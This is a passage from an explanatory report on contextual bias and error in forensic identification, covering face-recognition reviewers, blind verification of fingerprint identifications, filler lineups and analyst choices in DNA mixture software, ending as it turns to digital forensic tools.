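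These results don't establish that biographical details are more dangerous than scores, because all the faces in the search with scores were White and all those in the search with biographical details were Black. People generally find it harder to match faces of another race, and 69% of the participants were White. As Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge, the search with biographical details may therefore have been harder and left more room for bias. An experiment that showed both kinds of information with faces of both races could separate the effect of race from the effect of the information.

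Neither search included the true culprit, so everyone who picked a face was wrong: 74% of participants in the search with scores and 57% in the other. The experiment therefore measured how willing people were to choose someone from a list of innocent people, but it couldn't test whether accurate scores would have helped them find a real match. Most participants did badly on an attention check, and the researchers kept them in the analysis. If many of them overlooked the scores or details, the experiment would underestimate the effect on an attentive reviewer.

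Stewart and Kukucka recommend removing biographical details, hiding scores and shuffling the candidates. The case for removing a criminal record is stronger than the case for hiding the score, because the record isn't relevant to the task. They also suggest borrowing from police line-ups by adding people who can't be guilty, such as someone who had died before the crime. If a reviewer picked one of them, the agency would know it was a mistake, a warning it doesn't get from an ordinary candidate list.

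### Training and selecting reviewers

Many people who run these searches have had no training in comparing faces. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Across seven US government agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Requiring reviewers to take a course may not help much. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review of 12 published studies, in which training for facial reviewers did not improve accuracy overall relative to comparison groups. In half of the studies, the trained people did worse. An agency could therefore have poor reviewers even if it reports that all of them have completed training.

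Experience does not reliably make reviewers better at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but not because they had worked longer or had more training. In casework, reviewers seldom find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

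Choosing people who are already good at the task looks more promising. Individual scores in the 2015 study of candidate lists ranged from 20% to 85%, and White and colleagues recommended selecting staff using tests based on their actual work. Such testing would be cheap compared with developing a better algorithm, and an agency could repeat the tests to see whether a reviewer's performance had changed.

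A test that measures only accuracy could miss a reviewer's tendency to say "same person". *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared super-recognisers with forensic examiners and found both highly accurate. The super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and were more inclined to say "same person", while the examiners were slower and showed no such leaning. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work in which super-recognisers were more cautious than other people on difficult comparisons, so this tendency may depend on the task. A police agency should look separately at how often a job applicant accepts the wrong person and how often they miss the right one.

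### Combining two independent judgments

A similarity score is useful, but seeing it can influence the reviewer's judgment. One way to avoid this is to have the reviewer compare the faces without seeing the score, then combine the two results.

*Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an article from the University of New South Wales, describes a test in which combining one facial examiner's responses with those of the best algorithm produced perfect accuracy. Neither had achieved this alone. The method works when the two make different mistakes, because a confident correct answer from one can outweigh a hesitant wrong answer from the other. An examiner who has already seen the algorithm's answer is more likely to make the same mistake.

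Merino and colleagues note that the test had only 20 pairs of faces. A method that got one pair in seven wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. The test also compared faces in pairs, whereas the algorithm has already selected everyone on a candidate list for their similarity, so its scores may be less useful for telling the right person from the others.

People and algorithms also aren't fully independent. For pairs of images of the same person, Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's similarity ratings and the algorithm's scores. They also cite research suggesting that people and algorithms tend to make mistakes on the same faces. Combining their judgments would help least when both mistake a look-alike for the person being sought.

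A reviewer could rate each candidate without seeing the software's scores, and a colleague could then combine the ratings and scores using a fixed formula. The agency would have to develop the formula using searches with known answers and images similar in quality to those in its casework. Otherwise, the formula might give too much weight to a score from a blurred image. The agency would also have to keep the reviewer's original ratings, so that a defence expert could see whether the suspect ranked highly because of the reviewer's rating or the software's score.

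Merino and colleagues found no evidence that agencies combine judgments in this way. Usually a reviewer looks through the algorithm's list, which is easier because it needs no formula and produces one answer. But an agency that does this shouldn't treat the reviewer's agreement as a second, independent identification.

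## Verifying a result without knowing the first examiner's answer

Fingerprint laboratories normally have a second examiner check an identification before they report it. This check protects an innocent suspect only if the second examiner might disagree. In the Mayfield case, the FBI's verifier already knew the first examiner's conclusion. In blind verification, the second examiner reaches a conclusion without knowing the first examiner's. This removes one reason for both to make the same mistake, but they could still misread the same prints in the same way.

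### How much a second opinion adds

An error gets past both examiners with probability

P(both err) = P(first errs) × P(second errs, given that the first erred).

Suppose the first examiner falsely identifies 0.2% of non-mated pairs, as examiners did in the 2025 test by the FBI and Noblis. If the second examiner's errors are completely independent of the first's, both will make the mistake on

0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004,

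or four pairs in a million. If the second examiner agrees with half of the first's errors, the figure is

0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001,

or one pair in 1,000. The second examiner has then only halved the error rate, and a court that assumed independence would be wrong by a factor of 250.

Blinding alone can't guarantee the lower figure, because some pairs are more misleading than others. If one non-mated pair in 100 fools 20% of examiners and the other 99 fool nobody, the average error rate is still 0.2%. But two examiners who never communicate will both be fooled on 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004 of pairs, or one in 2,500, which is 100 times the figure for full independence.

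False exclusions show a milder version of this. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), the FBI and Noblis's first large test, 169 examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the mated pairs they judged good enough for an identification. If those errors had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded a mated pair about 0.56% of the time. The researchers estimated 0.85%, because some pairs were easier to exclude wrongly than others. At that rate, a blind verifier would repeat about 11% of false exclusions. Ulery and colleagues later put the figure at 19%. On either estimate, a blind check would catch at least four-fifths of false exclusions.

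False identifications look even easier to catch. Five examiners made six of them in the 2011 test and 23 were made in the newer one, but in neither test did two examiners make the same one. However, neither test seems to have included a look-alike as convincing as the harder pair in Koehler and Liu's Chinese test, which was wrongly called a match in 28% of responses. A blind verifier would presumably repeat that mistake more than a quarter of the time. Blind verification is therefore a good defence against one person's lapse, but less so against a very close non-match.

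Some of the benefit of verification comes simply from having a different person do it. Ulery and colleagues point out that a few examiners make a disproportionate share of the false exclusions, so a verifier chosen at random will probably be less error-prone than the person who made the mistake. A laboratory would lose some of that benefit if examiners could choose their own verifiers, or if the same two people always checked each other's work.

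### What the verifier doesn't know

Laboratories use the word "verification" for several procedures that differ in how much they conceal.

| Procedure | What the verifier doesn't know | What can still suggest the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open verification | Nothing relevant | The first examiner's marks, notes, conclusion and reputation |
| Blind verification | The first examiner's marks, notes and conclusion | The queue the case arrives in, a colleague's remark, or signs that the candidate came from a database search |
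| Verification also blind to the software | The above, plus the candidate's rank and score | The queue, and the fact that someone chose this candidate |
| Comparison with fillers | Which of several prints is the suspect's | A suspect's print that resembles the latent print much more than the fillers do |

The US Army's crime laboratory tried blind verification on every comparison conclusion for six months. Wortman (2018) explains in *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* that verifiers received only the latent prints and the reference prints. They didn't know whether a reference print came from an AFIS search or belonged to the victim, but they could ask about the surface the latent print was on. The verifier and the first examiner compared their conclusions afterwards.

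Hiding the search itself has a drawback, because a verifier who doesn't know about it loses a reason to distrust a close resemblance.

Colleagues can undo any of these arrangements by talking to each other. Gibb and Riemen imagine an examiner who hands over a case saying "here is an easy identification", or who mentions that they promised the detective a result before lunch. Either remark could go unrecorded in the file. Having a case manager pass the prints from one examiner to the other would prevent most of these exchanges.

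Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that laboratories should abandon open verification because it is "worse than ineffective". They write that it can reinforce the first examiner's error while giving the impression that two people reached the conclusion independently. In their example, a firearms examiner wrongly matched bullets in a 2023 proficiency test, and a colleague who knew the examiner's conclusion verified it.

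Open verification can give a false impression, but one example can't show that it catches no errors. A verifier who agrees with half of the first examiner's errors still catches the other half. In the 2009 experiment on verification, knowing a colleague's conclusion made fingerprint examiners more cautious without increasing their errors. The better argument for blinding is that it should make the second opinion more independent, so a court can give it more weight.

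### The Dutch police workflow

The Dutch national police have built blind examination into their fingerprint system. Gibb and Riemen describe the process, which can involve eight examiners:

1. An examiner who knows about the case judges the latent print's quality and decides how much effort it deserves. Nobody else in the search process has that knowledge, and examiners don't work on cases from their own region.
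2. An examiner launches a search using the features that the software has marked, but doesn't assess the result.
3. A different examiner compares the candidates and records a hit or no hit. If there is no hit, this examiner corrects the marked features and searches again. Another examiner may then repeat the process, depending on the level of effort set at the start.
4. After a hit, two more examiners each carry out a full examination. They lock their analysis of the latent print before they see the nominated reference print, and they use blue for any feature they notice only with its help. The system greys out the case in the other examiner's queue, so neither can see the other's work.
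5. If both identify the same person, each charts the matching features, and the system puts both opinions and both charts in the report.
6. If they disagree, three more examiners can analyse and compare the prints separately before meeting to discuss them. They have a temporary chair but no hierarchy. They agree on the most reliable features and use these for a final comparison. If they still can't agree, the most conservative opinion prevails, which in practice means "inconclusive".

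Before the last step, the examiners ask the police forensic unit whether it needs an answer on the disputed print. Often it doesn't, because examiners have already identified other prints from the same person. Skipping the last step saves a lot of work but leaves the disagreement unresolved. If the case reaches court, the prosecution shouldn't count the disputed print as further evidence merely because the other identifications are secure.

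The two examiners in step 4 are blind to each other, but their queue contains only prints that an earlier examiner has matched to a candidate. An examiner who knows how the system works can therefore infer the expected answer before she opens a case.

Suppose 98 of every 100 nominated hits are correct. An examiner who always agreed would be right 98% of the time and would get little feedback that she had stopped looking for differences. The two wrong hits would also be easy to miss, because people overlook rare targets more often (the low prevalence effect). Adding two verifiers who share the same expectation provides less protection than adding two who work independently. If the first examiner's error rate were 0.2% and each verifier repeated half of the errors that reached her, both verifiers would repeat an error in one of every 2,000 comparisons. If all three examiners had that error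 rate and worked fully independently, they would all make the same error on eight pairs in a billion.

According to the 2011 paper *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, verification is truly blind only if examiners don't know that they are verifying identifications, so the laboratory should give them a mixture of conclusions to check. If the Dutch police added 50 close non-matches to every 100 nominated hits, an examiner who always agreed would be right only 65% of the time, but examiners would have to make 50% more comparisons. Fewer non-matches might be enough to keep examiners alert, but the police would have to test that.

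Gibb and Riemen do not report the workflow's error rate or how often the two blind examiners disagree. Separating the tasks is sensible, but its effect on accuracy remains unknown.

### Hiding the suspect among known non-matches

Adding fillers can conceal which answer would incriminate the suspect. Quigley-McBride and Wells tested this idea in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination* (2017) and published a paper on it in 2018. The examiner compares the latent print with several reference prints, one from the suspect and the others, the fillers, from people who can't have left it. Learning of a confession might make her keener to identify someone, but she still wouldn't know which print is the suspect's. If she chooses a filler, the laboratory knows she has made a mistake.

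Huang, in *Examining the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Fingerprint Lineups using Fingerprint Matching Techniques*, reports that the 2018 experiments showed that fillers could reduce or eliminate bias. Later research suggests that they also have a cost. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, asked students to compare latent prints with either the suspect's print alone or the suspect's print and three fillers. The fillers were close non-matches, and students who chose one learned immediately that they were wrong. These are the results for 105 forensic science students:

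| Conclusion | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a suspect who was the source | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Identified a suspect who was not the source | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Found no match when the suspect was the source | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Found no match when the suspect was not the source | 70.1% | 37.2% |

With fillers, students identified innocent suspects about a third as often. An identification became stronger evidence, as its likelihood ratio rose from about 2.2 to 4.6. But they also identified fewer of the true sources, and a finding of "no match" became slightly weaker evidence of innocence. An experiment with 347 other students had similar results.

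The fillers protected innocent suspects mainly by attracting some of the mistaken identifications. When the suspect was not the source, the forensic students chose a filler in 53.1% of their answers. These answers were wrong, but they identified people whom the police would never arrest. Immediate feedback did not eliminate the students' overconfidence. In both experiments, people who identified a print were more overconfident when the set included fillers.

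Rath and colleagues gave the students no confession or other biasing information, so these results don't show how well fillers protect against bias. The students also couldn't answer "inconclusive". In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners gave that answer more often, and made fewer correct identifications, when they compared a latent print with several prints instead of one. Errors were rare, so there were few for the fillers to prevent.

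Good fillers are hard to find. Huang used an algorithm to build sets from a public database of about 1,900 fingerprints and asked an expert to assess them. The prints were generally not similar enough to challenge an examiner, and Huang concluded that a laboratory would need a very large database. Police forces have databases that large, but someone would still have to search them and confirm that each filler came from a person who couldn't have left the print, for example because they were in prison at the time.

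After an AFIS search, a laboratory already has a set of similar prints. It could give the verifier the nominated print and several other candidates from the same list in random order, without saying which one the first examiner chose. This would require no extra search. The other candidates aren't known to be non-matches, so the laboratory couldn't automatically treat the choice of one of them as an error, but that choice would be a reason to re-examine the first identification.

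Rath and colleagues favour a different proposal, which nobody has yet tested. A case manager would give the examiner two pairs of prints, the real pair and a mock pair with a known answer, without saying which was which. The examiner would judge each pair on its own, which is easier than choosing among several similar prints. The mock pairs could also solve the problem of a queue that contains only hits.

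### Which conclusions get a second look

Laboratories in the United States require a second examiner to verify identifications, but only some verify other conclusions, according to *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020). Verifying only identifications does not catch false exclusions, which are much more common than false identifications and can leave the real offender free.

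Examiners may not realise how often they wrongly exclude mated pairs. In the 2011 test, 85% of them did so at least once, although 65% said they were unaware of ever having made such an error since their training. Checking only the exclusions that seemed difficult would miss some errors, because examiners rated 13 of the 450 false exclusions "very easy" or "obvious". Blind verification could reduce false exclusions from 7.5% of the test's mated pairs to less than 1%, and NIST's expert group cited research suggesting that it may help most with exclusions.

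Verifying every conclusion is difficult because database searches produce so many exclusions. The invented laboratory makes 1,445 comparisons in 100 searches and finds 30 matches. Verifying only the identifications would add 30 comparisons, while verifying everything would add 1,445. The laboratory could add fewer comparisons by checking the identifications and the top-ranked candidate in each of the 70 unsuccessful searches, for a total of 100. This would catch the missed matches that the software had ranked first, but not those further down the list. The Dutch police use another approach, in which a new examiner may repeat an unsuccessful search.

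A laboratory with fewer comparisons can check more of its conclusions. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, Houston's firearms examiners verify every case in which they compare items or find them unsuitable for comparison. Only some of these checks are blind. Managers choose the cases in which the second examiner can't see the first one's notes.

### How often verifiers disagree

The most direct evidence comes from a European study of firearms casework, which Scurich and Albright describe as the only empirical study of verification in that field. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. If 2% of open verifications ended in disagreement, for example, about 9% of blind ones would.

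The difference was greater when the first examiner had higher professional status, such as permission to testify in court. Status has no bearing on whether the marks on two bullets agree, so deference seems the most likely explanation. The study shows that open verifiers agree more often, but because nobody knew which bullets came from the same gun, it cannot show how many of the extra disagreements under blinding would have corrected an error.

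Most disagreements between fingerprint examiners don't involve a false identification. Hicklin and colleagues report that a second examiner working independently reproduced 87% of identifications of mated pairs and 80% of exclusions of non-mated pairs. When the two disagreed, usually one had reached a conclusion and the other thought the prints didn't contain enough detail.

Blind verification can therefore create a lot of work for each false identification it catches. In the 2011 test, 99.8% of identifications were correct. Out of 1,000 identifications, a blind verifier would disagree with about 130 correct ones and, at best, both false ones. The test used difficult prints, so the burden in ordinary casework should be smaller. But if a laboratory saw many disagreements after introducing blind verification, that wouldn't necessarily mean its examiners had been identifying the wrong people.

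Agreement between two examiners is also weak evidence that every competent examiner would reach the same conclusion. Hicklin and colleagues took seven pairs of prints on which between 9 and 15 examiners had all reached the same conclusion and gave each pair to at least 25 more examiners, and none of the seven remained unanimous.

### Settling and recording a disagreement

How a laboratory settles disagreements between examiners affects how much blinding achieves. If the two examiners talk until they agree, the more senior or more confident one may prevail, and the file may show only the final answer. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes a safeguard in Houston's firearms section, where the manager records both original conclusions before the examiners discuss them. The defence would need those conclusions to know that the identification had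 been in dispute.

When one examiner identifies a person and another excludes them, which examiner is more likely to be wrong depends on how the police found the suspect. In the 2011 test, pairs of examiners contradicted each other in this way on 7.7% of mated comparisons and 0.23% of non-mated ones, counting only cases in which both reached a conclusion. If half of all comparisons are mated, the exclusion is wrong about 97% of the time. But if only one candidate in 100 is the true source, as might happen with long candidate lists, the identification is wrong about 75% of the time. These figures are rough because the rate for non-mated pairs rests on only six false identifications.

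When two examiners disagree, the Dutch rule is to report the more cautious answer. This protects innocent suspects but gives up some correct identifications. If two blind examiners each reproduce 87% of correct identifications, at least one will fail to do so in 13% to 24% of cases, depending on how much their doubts overlap. Sending those cases to three more examiners recovers some of the identifications but takes considerably more time.

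No rule in England and Wales or the United States requires anything as thorough for every identification. The Code of Practice for England and Wales requires only some blind checking of critical findings. According to Scurich and Albright, open verification was still widespread in 2026.

A laboratory that can verify only some cases blind shouldn't rely on examiners to say which comparisons were hard, because examiners in the 2011 test rated only two of their six false identifications as difficult. A poor latent print, a candidate from a large database and the absence of other evidence against the suspect are better reasons to ask for a blind second opinion.

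## Setting the inputs for DNA mixture software

Evidence from a door handle or a weapon often contains DNA from several people. Laboratories increasingly use software to assess whether a suspect contributed to such a mixture. An analyst still chooses the program's data and assumptions, and may already know the suspect's profile, so the result is less independent of the analyst than it may look.

A laboratory typically examines about 20 locations in the DNA. A person has two alleles at each location, one from each parent, and the two may be the same. The instrument shows each allele as a peak on a chart, and more DNA usually gives a taller peak. The software works out which combinations of people's profiles could have produced the peaks, then calculates a likelihood ratio:

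LR = P(peaks | the suspect contributed) ÷ P(peaks | an unknown person contributed instead).

A ratio of 1,000 means that the peaks are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. A ratio below 1 favours the unknown person, and zero excludes the suspect.

### What the analyst decides

1. Which peaks are real. Copying the DNA creates stutter, a small false peak next to a true one. The Forensic Biology Section's *Procedure for Analysis and Interpretation of STR DNA Profiles* (2026), in force at North Carolina's state crime laboratory since January, gives average stutter at one location as 9% of the true peak's height. A peak of 90 units beside one of 1,000 could therefore be stutter or another person's allele. STRmix, the program this laboratory uses, models stutter itself, but the analyst must delete other false peaks. **The suspect's profile could sway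 this choice**, because an analyst who knows that he has a certain allele has a reason to keep a doubtful peak.
2. The detection threshold. Laboratories usually ignore peaks below a set height, to avoid mistaking noise for DNA. Brinkac, Richetelli and colleagues (2023), in *DNAmix 2021*, surveyed 86 laboratories in 2021–22 and found default thresholds from 40 to 200 units. Only three laboratories let analysts change a default threshold at their own discretion, so the suspect's profile should have little influence here. However, 69 laboratories considered peaks below the threshold when estimating the number of contributors.
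3. The number of contributors. Nobody normally has more than two alleles at a location, so the analyst finds the location with the most alleles, halves that number and rounds up. The heights of the peaks may suggest adding another person. **The suspect's profile could sway this choice** if he fits the mixture only when the analyst assumes an extra contributor.
4. The competing hypotheses. The analyst may assume that the victim's DNA is present, or consider whether a relative of the suspect contributed. **The suspect's profile could sway this choice** if the analyst picks the hypotheses after seeing how well he fits.
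5. Whether to rerun the program. The analyst may change the settings or the number of contributors if the first result looks wrong. **The suspect's profile could sway this choice most easily**, because the analyst may now know his likelihood ratio too.
6. How to report the result. Of the 22 laboratories in the survey that used a single minimum ratio for calling someone "included", six set it at 2 and eight at 1,000. A ratio of 100 would count as an inclusion in the first group but not in the second. **The suspect's profile could sway this choice** if the analyst has several results and can decide which to report.

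### Seventeen analysts and one mixture

The best-known study of bias in DNA interpretation, *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011), used evidence from a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia and did not involve this kind of software. One of the attackers had agreed to testify against other men in return for a lighter sentence. The men denied taking part, and state law required evidence to corroborate his testimony. The original analysts concluded that one of the men "cannot be excluded" as a contributor to the DNA mixture, which gave the prosecution the corroboration it needed.

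The researchers gave the same DNA charts to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory. The analysts, who had an average of about nine years' experience, also received the profiles of the victim and three suspects and the technical details of the tests, but no information about the plea bargain. Twelve excluded the man, four said the evidence was inconclusive and only one agreed with the original analysts.

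All 17 analysts worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines, so their disagreement is good evidence that interpreting a difficult mixture involves personal judgment. It is much weaker evidence that the plea bargain biased the original analysts. The study used a single mixture, and the researchers did not randomly assign which analysts heard about the case. The original analysts apparently worked in a different laboratory, which may have had different rules.

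They could also have held an ordinary minority opinion. One of the 17 analysts without the case information reached the same conclusion, so the true share among similar analysts could plausibly be as high as 29%. Nobody knows whether the man's DNA was in the mixture, so the study can't show who was right. Because all 17 analysts had his profile, the study didn't test whether seeing it affects how an analyst reads the mixture. Dror and Hampikian acknowledged that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework and that they could not estimate the size of any bias.

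Later tests used mixtures with known contributors. A 2015 CSIDDS blog post, *Forensics examples of errors in DNA casework*, quotes a press report on one that NIST ran in 2013 with analysts from 108 laboratories. The suspect's DNA was not in the mixture, but 70% of the analysts said it might be, and only 6% excluded him. Analysts can evidently include the wrong person even when they haven't been told about a plea bargain.

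In a newer test with 106 participants from 52 laboratories, most false inclusions involved one mixture, where the person wrongly included was a sibling of a real contributor. Most false inclusions and false exclusions occurred when participants had misjudged the number of contributors. Neither test compared analysts who had received biasing case information with analysts who had not, so most of the direct evidence about DNA analysts still comes from the Georgia case.

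### Two contributors or three

Suppose the police in the invented burglary swab the window frame and get a DNA mixture. At one location the chart shows four alleles, numbered 11, 13, 14 and 16, and each makes up 10% of the alleles at that location in the population. Adam, who is innocent, has two copies of allele 11. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore peak heights and assume that all four alleles are real, none is missing and the contributors are unrelated.

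If there were two contributors and Adam was one of them, the other would have to supply alleles 13, 14 and 16. Nobody has three alleles at this locus, so the likelihood ratio is zero and Adam is excluded.

If there were three contributors, Adam could be one of them. The other two people would supply four alleles, which must include 13, 14 and 16, and the fourth could be any of the alleles on the chart. There are 60 ordered ways to do this, each with a probability of 0.1⁴:

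60 × 0.1⁴ = 0.006.

If Adam did not contribute, three unknown people would supply six alleles that include all four on the chart and no others. There are 1,560 ordered ways to do this:

1,560 × 0.1⁶ = 0.00156.

The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.006 ÷ 0.00156 ≈ 3.8. Adding one contributor has turned an exclusion into weak evidence against Adam. If he had alleles 11 and 13 instead, the choice would hardly matter:

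| Adam's alleles | Two contributors | Three contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 11 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 11 and 13 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

Real programs can allow for false or undetected peaks, so they might give a very low ratio instead of zero. They also multiply the ratios from all the locations. If the other locations gave a combined ratio of 10,000 under either assumption, the total would be zero with two contributors and about 38,000 with three.

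The four peaks can't show which assumption is right, because counting alleles gives only a minimum number of people. *Estimating the number of contributors to two-, three-, and four-person mixtures* cites an analysis of 13 locations in which about 3% of three-person mixtures looked as if they could come from two people, and about 76% of four-person mixtures looked as if they could come from two or three. Modern tests cover more locations, which should make the count more reliable, but it is less reliable when contributors are related because relatives share more alleles.

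The North Carolina procedure tells analysts to choose the smallest number of contributors that explains the data. It warns that assuming too many raises the risk of a false inclusion, while assuming too few raises the risk of a false exclusion. If the other locations also fit two people, an analyst who follows this rule without seeing Adam's profile will exclude him. An analyst who has seen how well Adam fits elsewhere may start looking for signs of a third person.

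### How much the number matters in real cases

Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of considering different numbers of contributors in identification problems*, tested this with 152 mixtures from Portuguese police casework. For each mixture they had the profile of a person linked to the case and an expert's estimate of two or three contributors. They recalculated the likelihood ratio with one contributor more, and for the three-person mixtures also with one fewer. These are the results for the two programs that use peak heights:

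| Change in contributors | Program | Ratio changed less than tenfold | Ratio changed more than 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to three | EuroForMix | 97% | 0% |
| Two to three | STRmix | 67% | 4% |
| Three to four | EuroForMix | 97% | 0% |
| Three to four | STRmix | 70% | 13% |
| Three to two | EuroForMix | 60% | 9% |
| Three to two | STRmix | 9% | 1% |

In the last row, STRmix gave an error or a ratio of zero for 87% of the mixtures, because it could not fit the peaks to only two people. These results can reveal an estimate that is too low, but the program seldom gave them when the estimate included an extra person.

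A large change in the ratio doesn't always alter the practical conclusion. Assuming one more contributor to one mixture reduced STRmix's ratio from about 2 × 10²² to 6.5 million, which is still strong evidence. But assuming one fewer in another mixture reduced EuroForMix's ratio from about 5 × 10²¹ to 6, which is almost no evidence. In one case, the ratio from LRmix Studio, a simpler program, went from about 2,200 to 1 in favour of the person's DNA being present to about 1,000 to 1 against.

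Adding a contributor tended to lower the likelihood ratio in STRmix and raise it in EuroForMix, but the ratio for an individual mixture could rise or fall in either program. An analyst therefore couldn't strengthen the case against every suspect just by assuming more contributors. The greater danger is that an analyst tries two contributor numbers and then finds reasons to prefer the one that gives the expected answer.

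These percentages don't measure how often an analyst's choice of the number of contributors would implicate an innocent person. Costa and colleagues did not calculate ratios for people known not to have contributed, and nobody knew the true number. The study also ran each calculation only once. STRmix explores possible profiles partly at random, so some of its largest changes may have come from a run that had not reached a stable answer.

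### Where software narrows discretion

Software can take some difficult decisions away from the analyst. STRmix assigns a weight to each possible combination of alleles, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which ones belong together. In North Carolina, analysts also can't change the default settings without written permission.

DNA mixture software improves on the older methods. Dror and Hampikian describe earlier NIST research in which laboratories received identical charts and calculated how rare a matching profile would be. Their answers ranged from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in 1.18 × 10¹⁵, a difference of a factor of about 2.7 billion.

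In *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation*, participants interpreted the same samples with the same program. For one sample, their likelihood ratios varied 400-fold, from 20,000 to 8 million, and some participants called the result inconclusive or excluded the person. For another sample with much more DNA, the ratios varied only tenfold. The largest differences came from the number of contributors participants assumed, followed by their decisions to leave out certain DNA locations and the peaks they entered. Random variation between runs had the smallest effect. Much of the disagreement that remained when everyone used the same program therefore came from people's choices, though the samples differed from NIST's, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

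The choice of program also affects the ratio. For one of the Portuguese mixtures, with two contributors assumed in both programs, LRmix Studio gave a ratio of about 1,800 and EuroForMix gave 85 million. LRmix Studio uses less of the evidence because its calculation includes which alleles are present but not the peak heights. Neither figure is a simple mistake, but a court that hears only one will not know how much it depends on the program.

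Cybergenetics, which sells TrueAllele, says in *TrueAllele helps solve 50-year-old James Richard Clark serial killer cold case* that all laboratories and analysts get the same likelihood ratio from the same data with the program. Even if that is true, consistency between analysts doesn't show that the program's assumptions are right. The claim also doesn't apply to laboratories that use other programs and choose their own number of contributors.

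A single likelihood ratio also may not show how many times the analyst ran the program before getting it. Under the North Carolina procedure, the likelihood ratio itself can be a reason to reconsider the number of contributors and rerun the program with one more or one fewer. The procedure also directs analysts to investigate results that are not "intuitively correct", such as a ratio of zero at a single location for a suspect who has high ratios everywhere else and appears by eye to fit the mixture.

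There are good technical reasons to investigate when a suspect matches at many locations but fails at one, since the program may not have run for long enough or the analyst may have entered the wrong peaks. But an innocent brother of the real contributor could produce the same result. If analysts look for errors when a suspect is unexpectedly excluded but not when he is unexpectedly included, they will correct more false exclusions than false inclusions. The procedure's examples of suspicious results include unexpected exclusions but not unexpected inclusions.

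### Fixing the inputs before opening the suspect's profile

Sequential unmasking began in DNA work and also suits DNA mixture software. NIST's *Forensic DNA Interpretation and Human Factors* (2024), written by an expert group, recommends that analysts decide whether a mixture is suitable for interpretation, and document which peaks they remove, before they see the suspect's profile. It also recommends extra review, such as a blind check by a colleague, when biasing information might affect a borderline decision about suitability.

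A laboratory could extend this to every input. The analyst would edit the peaks, record the number of contributors and state the hypotheses in general terms. If the analyst can reasonably assume that the victim's DNA is present, they would then add the victim's profile and record any change. The program would then work out the possible contributors' profiles, and the laboratory would lock the file before anyone opened the suspect's profile.

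STRmix lets analysts interpret a mixture first and compare the suspect's profile with the saved result afterwards, which is the usual order in North Carolina. They can't edit the peaks or the program's settings during that comparison. But they can start a new interpretation if they don't trust the result, so how well this protects against bias depends on the rules for reruns.

In 2021–22, most laboratories required analysts to record the number of contributors first, but many let them change it later:

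| Rule on recording the number before comparison with the suspect | Laboratories |
|---|---|
| Required, with no change afterwards | 36 |
| Required, with changes allowed afterwards | 38 |
| Not required | 7 |
| Inconsistent answers | 5 |

Brinkac and colleagues also found that 46 of the 86 laboratories allowed analysts to change the number after the statistical analysis. Yet 52 of the 58 that used this kind of software said analysts generally could not use the likelihood ratio as a reason to rerun it. At least 12 laboratories must have given both answers. These laboratories may allow changes for other reasons, such as a warning that the program has not reached a stable result. The distinction is sensible in principle, but it is hard to enforce if the analyst sees the warning and the likelihood ratio together.

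Keeping case information from analysts was less common. Of 83 laboratories, 68 gave them all the available information at the start, while 12 used a case manager or a computer system to restrict it. The survey is several years old and laboratories volunteered for it, so it may not describe current practice well. But at least one state laboratory, North Carolina's, still allows analysts to reconsider the number of contributors after seeing a likelihood ratio, according to its 2026 procedure.

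When a database search produces the suspect, the laboratory has already interpreted the mixture without knowing whose profile to expect, but it can lose this protection against bias if it later interprets the mixture again. North Carolina uses STRmix to calculate a likelihood ratio for some older samples after a database hit, when the analyst may already know the suspect's profile. Two senior staff members must review a change to the original assumptions. It would be safer for someone who has not seen the hit to set the new inputs.

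As with fingerprints, blind review of changes seems better than a ban on them. NIST notes that analysts sometimes discover how complex a mixture is only after the statistical analysis, particularly when relatives may be involved. If the first estimate was wrong, a ban would stop them from correcting it. With blind review, a second analyst who has not seen the suspect's profile or the likelihood ratio would assess the mixture, and the laboratory would have to report the results before and after any change.

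When the evidence can't settle the number of contributors, the analyst may not need to choose one. *Performance of a method for weighting a range* examines a way to calculate the likelihood ratio across a range of possible numbers, each given a weight. In the 2021–22 survey, only four laboratories said they dealt with uncertainty by reporting such a ratio. North Carolina now permits it on rare occasions, after the analyst consults the technical leader. The analyst must still choose the range, so the laboratory should set it in advance too.

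## Checking what digital forensic tools report

Software for examining phones and computers reports its results in ordinary words, such as "searched for" or "last viewed", whereas DNA software produces a number that an expert has to explain. A detective can read the phone and computer results without help and may not realise that the software has interpreted anything.

### From a seized phone to a report

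The examiner first extracts the data by copying it from the device. Much of it sits in databases that apps keep for their own use. The device copy used in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) contained 61 apps, 2,864 databases and 5,870 tables. Forensic software parses these databases, translating the fields it recognises into readable entries such as messages and times. It may also sort the results, for example by labelling pictures that seem to show weapons. The examiner then searches the results and interprets what she finds.

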